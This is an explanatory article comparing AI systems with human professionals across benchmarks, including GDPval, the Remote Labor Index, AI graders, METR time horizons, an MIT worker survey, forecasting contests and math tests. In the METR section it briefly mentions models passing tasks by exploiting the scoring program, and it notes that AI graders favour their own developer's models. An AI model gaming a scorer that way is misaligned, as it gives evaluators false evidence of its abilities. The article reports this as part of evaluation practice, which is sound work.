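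The scoring rules differ too, but for GPT-5 a client's acceptance was a looser standard than an expert's preference. GPT-5 won about 39% of its GDPval comparisons, and second-round graders judged the work unusable in about 29% of their verdicts on its losses. If those verdicts are typical, roughly 0.61 × 0.29, or 18%, of its deliverables were unfit for use, and a grader could have accepted the other 82%. The same model completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. The difference in scoring rules can't explain that gap. An eight-second video delivered to a client who had ordered an eight-minute one would have failed under either rule.

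Preference grading can also be lenient, because a grader who dislikes both deliverables still has to rank them. A model can therefore win with work that a client would refuse. The Remote Labor Index avoids this by requiring the AI's work to be acceptable as well as equal to the reference. This is a high standard because the reference is a completed professional job.

The remaining cause is how each test scores mistakes. An expert comparing two reports can prefer the clearer one despite a wrong figure. Agents' Last Exam gives a pass only for full marks, and a client may reject a whole project over one missing file. Suppose an agent gets each part of a ten-part project right 90% of the time, independently of the others. On average it gets 90% of the parts right, but it gets the whole project right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With twenty parts, that falls to 12%.

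The same arithmetic helps explain how the Remote Labor Index could stay near zero and then climb fast. An agent that gets each of ten parts right 70% of the time completes 3% of its projects. At 92% it completes 43%, although its reliability on each part has risen by less than a third. Real projects don't divide into ten equal, independent parts, so this is only an illustration. But all-or-nothing scores tend to understate progress at first and overstate it later, while averages show it more evenly.

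Whether one mistake should make a piece of work fail depends on the job. A wrong total can make a tax return useless, but a clumsy slide rarely ruins a presentation. GDPval's figure is a better guide for work that somebody will review and correct, and the Remote Labor Index is better for work that goes straight to the client.

### Using AI to do the grading

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers would like AI to do it. OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Coin-flipping would give 50% agreement. The grader's agreement was therefore 16 points above chance and the experts' was 21 points above, so the grader achieved about three quarters of the above-chance agreement between experts.

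The automatic grader also agreed less with the experts when it judged strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. The grader could not judge 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because they needed internet access. The researchers recommend human experts as the main graders and offer the automatic one as a cheaper substitute.

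*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, October 2026) is a much larger test of AI graders. It compares 4,501 worker ratings from the MIT survey with the scores of 33 AI judges, each a combination of a model and a way of prompting or training it. The workers rated answers on a nine-point scale, where 1 means the answer needs complete rework and 7 means it is just good enough to use without edits.

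The judges were fairly good at ranking answers. Lyu and Thompson took pairs of answers to the same task that workers had scored differently, and gave a judge one point for ranking them in the same order as the workers and half a point for a tie. All 33 judges beat chance, and the best scored 65.8%. But a simple statistical formula trained on 36,649 worker ratings scored 64.3% using only the words in each answer, without seeing the task. The judges' ability to rank answers may therefore depend little on expert understanding of the work.

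The 33 AI judges differed widely in how many answers they accepted as good enough. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3.0% and Llama 3.3 70B accepted 97.9%, while the median judge accepted 43.9%. Workers accepted 61.1%. Twenty-nine of the judges gave lower average scores than the workers.

An AI judge can rank work in the right order and still give scores that are useless for deciding which work is good enough. Suppose a paralegal gives five case summaries scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an AI judge gives the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The rankings are identical, but if a summary needs at least a 7 to be used as it is, three pass on the paralegal's scores and none on the judge's.

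A judge can be unreliable even when its average score is close to the workers'. GPT-OSS-120B's average differed from theirs by 0.12 points, but its scores bunched near the threshold of 7, so it accepted 78.4% of the answers. Judges' errors can also change the conclusions about whole occupations. By the workers' ratings, most of the sampled answers were acceptable in 68.7% of the 307 occupations with enough data, compared with 0.3% by Opus 4.7's ratings.

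Researchers often choose a judge by how well it orders answers, but a judge chosen this way can still misestimate how many answers are acceptable. Lyu and Thompson chose one this way on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. Its acceptance rate was off by 10.5 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 points when they chose a judge for its accuracy on acceptance. In one case, showing a judge several answers at once, together with worked examples, raised the share of pairs it ordered correctly from 59.6% to 65.8%, but the correlation between its average scores for occupations and the workers' averages fell from 0.25 to 0.09.

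Correcting the judges' scale with human ratings helps less than it seems to. Lyu and Thompson could adjust the judges so that their overall acceptance rate almost exactly matched the workers' rate, but a constant guess fitted to the same ratings, with no judge, did about as well. After correction, the best judge's scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Adding a judge to a small sample of human ratings made estimates hardly more precise than using the human ratings alone.

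The workers aren't a perfect standard either. Only one worker rated each answer, so when a worker and a judge disagree, nobody can tell which was wrong, and even a perfect judge could not predict a careless rating. But careless ratings should roughly cancel out across thousands of answers, so they can't easily explain why one judge accepts 3% and another 98%.

The Center for AI Safety found the same pattern on much larger projects. It built an AI judge that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. It set the judge's threshold using four earlier models, which human evaluators had given a combined automation rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge's automation rates were 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% from human evaluators. The judge still ranked the models almost exactly as people did.

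One of GPT-5.5's deliverables suggests why. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the 3D model in the right software would have noticed, but AI agents, including those used as judges, are still weak at operating such software. The example also shows why a threshold calibrated on last year's failures may not catch a new AI model's more convincing ones. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the human grading for each generation of models.

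### Leaderboards that leave people out

If AI judges are better at ranking than at measuring, one solution is to publish only rankings. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* does this with GDPval's tasks. The company collects blind comparisons between the deliverables of different models and turns them into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. The difference between two ratings gives the odds of winning:

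odds = 10^(difference / 400)

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison. Artificial Analysis sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and rates the other models relative to it. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1866, so it would be expected to beat DeepSeek's model in 82% of comparisons, or odds of about 4.6 to 1. Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) are close behind, and with margins of error of about 26 points each way, the top three could be in any order.

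These ratings don't show whether any of the models is better than a professional, because the comparison includes no professional's work. Opus 5.5's 82% could easily be mistaken for a GDPval score in a news story, but it comes from a comparison with another AI. The models' order can also change between tests. Claude Fable 5.2 is 36 points below Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, although it completed about twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index.

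Elo ratings can include people if the researchers put human work in the pool. The Remote Labor Index also has an Elo scale, with the human professionals' rating fixed at 1,000. In 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rating of 509, so the odds against it in a comparison with a professional's work were about 17 to 1.

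## Using task length as a common scale

GPT-5.5 scored 85%, 24% and 6% on tests with different tasks and rules, so the scores can't be combined into one measure of how much work the model can do. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI on long software tasks, proposed a common scale. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls this length the 50% time horizon.

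The scale works only if longer tasks are harder for AI, as they were on METR's tasks. METR's blog post of the same title (2025) reported that the time people needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. The post suggested this was because AI agents seemed to have the skills for single steps but struggled to string many of them together.

### From success rates to a time horizon

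METR runs a model on many tasks of known length and fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs, in minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which can take any value, while p itself has to stay between 0 and 1. On the right, α measures the model's general ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so α = β · log₂ t, and the 50% time horizon is

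t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. For an 80% chance the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((4.2 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 26 minutes. A smaller β makes the curve flatter and the two horizons further apart. If β were 0.3 and the 50% horizon were still 128 minutes, the 80% horizon would be about 5 minutes.

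METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of the task. People often take a two-hour horizon to mean that the AI works unattended for two hours, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's long tasks are ones that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes the next fault. A thousand one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task, because separate people could do them in parallel.

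The 50% chance is an average across tasks, and the model's chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. When METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who ran GPT-5 again on a failed task would therefore often get another failure.

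### METR's software tasks

METR's current suite, version 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some come from RE-Bench, and all 73 tasks added since the first version come from HCAST, another collection of software tasks that METR timed people on. The suite's tasks range from looking up a fact to work that takes about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR runs a model six times on each task, then checks for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.

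The first five rows of this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
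| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. Since 2023, it has doubled every 131 days when measured on the new suite and every 165 days on the old suite of 170 tasks. The models were mostly the same, so much of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. Switching to the new tasks raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

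The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because the suite has few tasks left that the best models fail. If a model passes nearly everything, its fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, where there is little data to locate the crossing precisely. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

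In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. The model still misread some nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement partly on background information because the task results alone could not settle the question.

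*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November update. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely cause is that developers train models by trial and reward, which is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

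### How long the work takes people

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, where errors would directly change the horizons of the strongest models. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. Across the whole suite, 29% of tasks have no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, and METR usually uses an expert's estimate instead.

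For the remaining tasks, METR hires professionals, typically about four per task, with about five years' experience on average. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length and leaves out the failures. Suppose three engineers finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, and a fourth gives up after 8. The geometric mean of the three successes is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. Counting the fourth attempt as 8 hours would raise the mean to the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8 hours, making the task 41% longer.

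*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found an effect of about this size. Counting people's failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Leaving those attempts out makes tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, so METR understates the horizons.

Other errors probably push the horizons up. METR asks its testers to work as fast as they can, but a contractor with no stake in the product may still work more slowly than an employee with a deadline. That makes the task look longer, and an AI that completes it gets credit for the extra time. An unmotivated contractor may also give up, and the average then excludes that attempt. METR's testers don't know the codebase or the project's history, so their times are closer to a new hire's, and METR thinks they are probably too long for someone doing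 the same work in their own job.

An error that affects every task equally changes the horizons but not the speed of progress. If all the recorded times are twice the true ones, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. Accordingly, ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

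The error undermines the trend only if it grows with task length. Suppose contractors take 1.5 times too long on one-hour tasks and 3 times too long on 16-hour tasks. An improvement from 1 hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings, would then be measured as an improvement from 1.5 hours to 48, which is five, so the doubling time would look 20% shorter than it is. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, which would have the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler could not check this without further data from METR.

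### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day. Its tasks are nearly all software work, and each is self-contained with a clear definition of success. Agents did worse on messier tasks in the original paper, and much worse in later work, when METR judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

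Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between clean tasks and ordinary work by comparing extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released on AI's performance on work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, which come from models' scores on a general index of AI ability, converted into hours. The ratios therefore include both the messiness of real work and any error in the conversion, and don't show the size of either. Even so, a 33-fold gap is a good reason not to read a horizon on METR's suite as hours of company work that an AI can take over.

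### Ratings by workers

The MIT survey covers far more kinds of work than METR's suite, although it leaves out tasks that language models seemed unlikely to help with. Mertens and colleagues collected 60,845 ratings of answers by 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each worker read one task from their own occupation and five models' answers to it, without being told that the answers came from AI. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would see it, and estimated how long the task would take a person.

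On this scale, 4 to 6 means the answer is useful after editing, 7 means it is just good enough to use as it is, 8 means it matches an average worker's, and 9 means it is better. The models scored at least 7 in 60% of the ratings, at least 8 in 49.7% and 9 in 27%. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected from the workers because of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar problems.

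One of the shortest tasks was to write out three bills by hand for a restaurant table after the till broke down. Two of the bills split a half-price plate of calamari, normally $12, so each should have included $3 for it, but one model charged $6 on each. One of the longest tasks, which takes about a week, was to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer's hourly workers.

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve as METR, with time in powers of ten instead of powers of two. For answers that were at least good enough to use, it is

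ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀ T

where T is the task's length in minutes. For a 90-minute task, log₁₀ T is 1.954 and the right side is 0.49, which gives a success rate of about 62%. For a 900-minute task, or 15 hours, the right side is 0.22 and the rate is about 56%. Making the task ten times as long costs the models only six or seven percentage points.

A time horizon is a poor summary of a curve this flat. The 50% horizon here is about 100 hours, while the 80% horizon is under three seconds. Both figures follow from the formula, but neither would help anyone decide what work to give the models.

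### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the curve for METR's tasks and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as their own −0.27. If success falls as steeply with length as it does on METR's tasks, AI would mostly fail at tasks of a given length until a better model arrives, and then mostly succeed, a pattern they call crashing waves. If the curve is flatter, like their own, each new model would be somewhat better at short and long tasks alike, which they call rising tides. Workers would then get more warning, but they couldn't protect themselves by moving to longer tasks.

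The table applies both slopes to an imaginary model that improves from 60% to 70% on 90-minute tasks.

| | Slope of METR's tasks (−1.08) | Slope of MIT survey (−0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 9-minute tasks | 82% → 87% | 66% → 75% |
| Success on 90-minute tasks | 60% → 70% | 60% → 70% |
| Success on 15-hour tasks | 34% → 44% | 53% → 64% |
| 50% time horizon | 3.6 → 9.1 hours | 48 → about 2,060 hours |

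The same improvement multiplies the horizon by 2.6 on the steep curve and by 43 on the flat one. Someone who looked only at horizons would think AI had made far more progress on the MIT tasks, although success rates rose by similar amounts. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. METR's wave also looks gentler in the table than the metaphor suggests, because even at a slope of −1.08 the model's success rate on 15-hour tasks rises by only about ten points.

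In the survey, Mertens and colleagues found that the leading models from 2025 were better than those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length. The slopes of performance against task length were almost identical for the older and newer models (−0.27 and −0.28). Models with more than 100 billion parameters had a steeper slope than smaller ones (−0.32 against −0.23), because their advantage was largest on short tasks.

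### Why the two curves differ

Very short tasks explain little of why METR's curve is steeper than the survey's. METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds, which models almost always complete, and the survey has few of those. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99. Mixing many models together doesn't explain the survey's flatter curve either, since the curves for individual models were nearly all much flatter than METR's.

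The durations are a more serious concern, because METR timed people on most of its tasks, while workers in the MIT study estimated the durations themselves, nearly always after reading the answers. Random errors in the durations flatten the curve, since some tasks recorded as long are really short and vice versa. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27, an error they consider implausibly large.

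That test probably underestimates the effect of reporting errors. It adds errors to the reported durations as if these were correct, but they already contain the workers' own errors. If about three quarters of the variation in reported durations is error, the measured slope is a quarter of the true one. Given how widely the reports vary, that requires a typical error of a factor of about 2.4, not 5.5. But the true lengths of the tasks would then differ far less than the reports do, which is hard to believe of a set that includes both restaurant bills and leadership programmes. If the typical error is a factor of two, the true slope is about −0.5, still less than half of METR's. Bad time estimates could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

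Careless rating would also flatten the curve. If workers clicked at random on some share of the answers, the slope would shrink by roughly that share, so about three quarters of the ratings would have to be random to explain the whole gap. There is no sign of this in the data, since workers who passed all four attention checks produced a slope of −0.267 and those who failed one produced −0.272.

Even careful workers may have been unable to judge the long tasks properly. The researchers told the models to answer in no more than 700 words, so that the workers could read five answers. Mertens and colleagues point out that this limit should hurt the models most on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper, and that 84% of the answers were under 600 words anyway. But the limit also changes what a long task involves. A person needs a week to design the leadership programme because they have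 to work out the schedule, budget and selection rules in detail. The model had to describe its programme in about a page, and a page can read well even if those details haven't been worked out. METR's scoring programs are harder to pass because they check whether the finished work does what the instructions asked.

Mertens and colleagues prefer to explain the difference in slopes by subject matter. METR's tasks are fairly deterministic software and research problems, while the survey covers a broad mix of work in which many different answers are acceptable. The survey's slope varied by occupation. It was −0.39 in personal care and service, −0.34 in architecture and engineering, and too close to zero to distinguish from no effect in about half of the job families. But in computing and mathematics it was −0.29, close to the average for the whole survey. If software work itself produced steep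 curves, the slope for this group should have been much closer to METR's −1.08.

This points to the form of the task more than its subject. Mertens and colleagues show how the slope could depend on dependent steps, meaning steps that must all go right for the result to be acceptable. If the number of such steps grows with a task's length as T^γ, the slope is

slope = −γ / σ

where σ measures how much the number of steps a model can complete before a fatal mistake varies from one attempt to another. A program of a thousand lines can fail because of one bad line, so γ is large. A page of advice with one weak paragraph may still be good enough to use, so γ is small. On this account both findings can be right. AI's skill at written answers rises like a tide, while its ability to deliver long projects that have to work when finished advances more like a wave. The theory fits the evidence, but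 neither team has counted the dependent steps in its tasks, so nobody has tested it directly.

### Unequal steps on METR's scale

METR's chart plots time on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether the two rises represent equal progress. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

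METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible function f, which the data could bend:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 3 minutes. A model that could do 3-minute tasks therefore needed only a little more ability to do 30-minute tasks, but much more to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time horizon had the same weakness in the MIT survey, where a flat curve meant that small improvements produced huge changes in hours.

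Nguyen and Fithian tested the old and new curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and the new curves predicted the results better. Most of the gain came from models of about GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' corrected horizons fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. The two methods gave nearly the same curves for the strongest models, so the reanalysis changes the chart's earlier points more than its latest ones.

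Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability, α, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. The chart is therefore a good record of how fast models have improved at METR's tasks, even though the hours on its axis are more meaningful at some points than at others.

They don't dispute the exponential trend, which doesn't depend on their formula. But they warn against assuming that the straight part of f continues past 30 hours, the length of the longest current tasks. If two-week tasks turn out to be barely harder for AI than two-day ones, horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement in models. If they are much harder, horizons could stall even as models keep improving.

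### The projection to 2030

Mertens and colleagues added the release date to their curve in order to project it forward. For the best models of each period,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.438 + 0.411 · R − 0.308 · log₁₀ T

where R is the number of years since January 2023. Each year multiplies the odds of success by e^0.411, or about 1.5. For the median task, which takes a person 2.75 hours, the formula gives about 57% in spring 2024, 70% in September 2025 and 93% in January 2030.

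Across nearly the whole range of tasks, from about six minutes to five days, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 for answers that are just good enough to use. They project 85% to 96% for the quality of an average worker and 78% to 91% for better than average.

By the same formula, the time horizon grows by a factor of 10^(0.411/0.308), or about 22, each year, so it doubles every 2.7 months. That is much faster than METR's doubling time of 131 days, yet success rates rise by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. A news story could report either the doubling time or the rise in success rates as the speed of AI progress.

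The projection assumes that models will keep improving at the pace of the survey period for more than four years after the newest model in the data. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep expanding and better training methods may become harder to find. So far, other tests show little sign of a slowdown. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, rose steeply in the year to November 2026. The index doesn't test written answers alone, so it can't confirm the MIT trend, but the rise is a reason not to treat the projection as an upper bound.

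It also assumes that the curve keeps its shape near 100%, where the data are thin. The failure rate matters a lot there, because a worker who has to catch 12 bad answers in every 100 has a different job from one who has to catch 3. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with a different standard curve, which is reassuring, although both curves are based on the same ratings.

The 88% to 97% range applies only to short, self-contained written tasks like those in the survey. A model that passes 93% of those in 2030 might still fail when it has to find the information itself, ask a colleague or open the right file. If the ratings of long answers were too high, the projection for long tasks is too high, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not reveal the error. To detect it, researchers would have to let the models do the whole week's work and check whether the result could be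 used.

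## Where machines win and lose, field by field

METR's suite and the MIT survey produced different curves partly because they tested different work, and the differences between whole fields are even larger. In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, while robots still failed at most household chores. Results also depend on which people the AI is compared with, because the same AI can beat the general public, tie with professionals and lose to the best professionals.

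### Forecasting

Metaculus, a website that collects predictions about world events, runs regular contests between bots and its own professional forecasters on concrete questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). This is a statistical tie, since chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time if the teams were equally good. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

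The result depends on which bots are in the team. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question. In the spring round, Metaculus compared the professionals with the bots that finished in the top ten of its leaderboard. That probably makes the bots look slightly better than they are, because a bot can finish there partly by luck. In the summer's individual rankings, four professionals still finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

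ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically level with them. One, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. The institute considers these a better test of judgement than the questions it generates from data series, where looking up past figures helps.

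But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the argument, but the objection is sound. The institute itself says the adjustment grows less reliable over time.

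The Metaculus Cup avoids this problem because people and bots compete live. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026. AI systems finished first and second when the contest ended in September, according to the news agency AFP.

A cup ranking also depends on who else entered. In spring 2026, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast on most of the questions, which is below the middle. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports these results and also reports that the median member of the public had fallen to 22nd on the ForecastBench leaderboard by October 2025. AI therefore beats ordinary people at forecasting and roughly ties with professionals, but how it compares with the very best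 people depends on the contest.

### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the best mathematicians under 20. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, while five human contestants had perfect scores. In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42, as did seven of the 666 contestants, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Since 42 is the maximum, the models could only tie the best contestants.

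The nonprofit First Proof tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so the solutions shouldn't be in any model's training data. Each problem must have a proof of at most 12 pages. In First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), each system had 24 hours and no human help, and about 30 referees graded the solutions without knowing which system wrote them.

The results came out in October 2026. ProofCouncil, which combines models from several companies, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888 (First Proof, 2026). GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, solved none. In June, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best system had solved six or seven of the ten problems in the previous batch.

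Mathematicians had solved all ten problems because First Proof included only problems that someone had already solved. Each problem came from a specialist who chose it and had no 24-hour deadline. A mathematician from another field might solve none of them in a day. The test therefore shows how often AI can reproduce a specialist's success, but not whether it is better or worse than mathematicians in general.

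In early October, OpenAI published results on 372 math problems that nobody had solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of them. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Specialists may have spent little time on some of the problems the model solved.

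### Science questions, law and diagnosis

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions written so that a web search doesn't give away the answers. On its hardest subset, experts with or working towards PhDs in the relevant subject scored 81.2%, and similarly qualified people from other subjects scored 21.9%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best models scored 93% in 2025. AI is clearly ahead on these questions, but they have short, settled answers, and scientists spend much of their time on questions that don't.

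In legal research, lawyers scored 69% and ChatGPT 74% in a 2025 comparison by the testing company Vals AI. That lead is small, and a different group of lawyers could have erased it. The comparison is also old for this field, so current models probably do better.

The figures for medical diagnosis are more dramatic but less informative. In Microsoft's study, an AI system scored at least 80% and physicians averaged 20%. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and, as Margondai and colleagues point out, are unusually hard to diagnose. Microsoft was also testing its own system. The study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary patients, most of whom have common illnesses, but it suggests that AI could help a doctor who is stuck on a rare one.

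### Interviews, persuasion and ideas

Some of the strongest results for AI come from work that involves talking to people. In a 2025 field experiment by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than interviews with human recruiters, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still in the job after a month.

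This comparison is one of the fairest in any field, because the applicants were real and the outcome was whether they got and kept a job. It covers only the interview, though, and only for customer service jobs. An AI might do worse at interviewing for a senior post, where the interviewer often has to persuade candidates as well as assess them.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either another participant or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was the more persuasive debater about 64% of the time, leaving out debates with no clear difference. Without those details, it had no clear advantage. Its human rivals were ordinary participants, so the study doesn't show how it would do against a trained salesperson or a trial lawyer.

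Creative work has a similar gap between average people and the best ones. In 2023 Koivisto and Grassini asked 256 people and several chatbots to think of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a rope. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, but the best human ideas were as good or better. Those chatbots are long obsolete, and this kind of brainstorming is a small part of a designer's job. The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid creative work because it includes video and 3D design. In November 2026, the best agent's work was still unacceptable for most of the projects in that test.

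### Clocks, pictures and screens

Clock reading became the standard example of a task that almost everyone could do but AI couldn't. On ClockBench, a set of 720 questions about 180 analogue clocks, the best model in 2025 scored 13.3% and people scored 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6% by March 2026, which narrowed the gap from 76 points to about 40 in less than a year. The models also made much larger mistakes than people, with a median error of between one and three hours compared with three minutes.

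The gap has probably narrowed further since then, although the evidence is indirect. *It's Always 10:10* (2026), published in October, used GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude models to report where the hands pointed in AI-generated pictures of clocks. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), published in November, used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 to read the time on generated clocks. Researchers would be unlikely to use these models for this if they misread half the clocks. But neither study compared the models with people, so it's still unclear whether the models have caught up.

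Other gaps in visual reasoning have closed. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts. Leading models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025, but by February 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%. The human and AI figures may come from different sets of puzzles, but that can't explain such a large rise in AI scores.

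On MMMU, which asks college-level questions about diagrams, charts and tables, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2% in February 2026, and the best human expert scored 88.6%.

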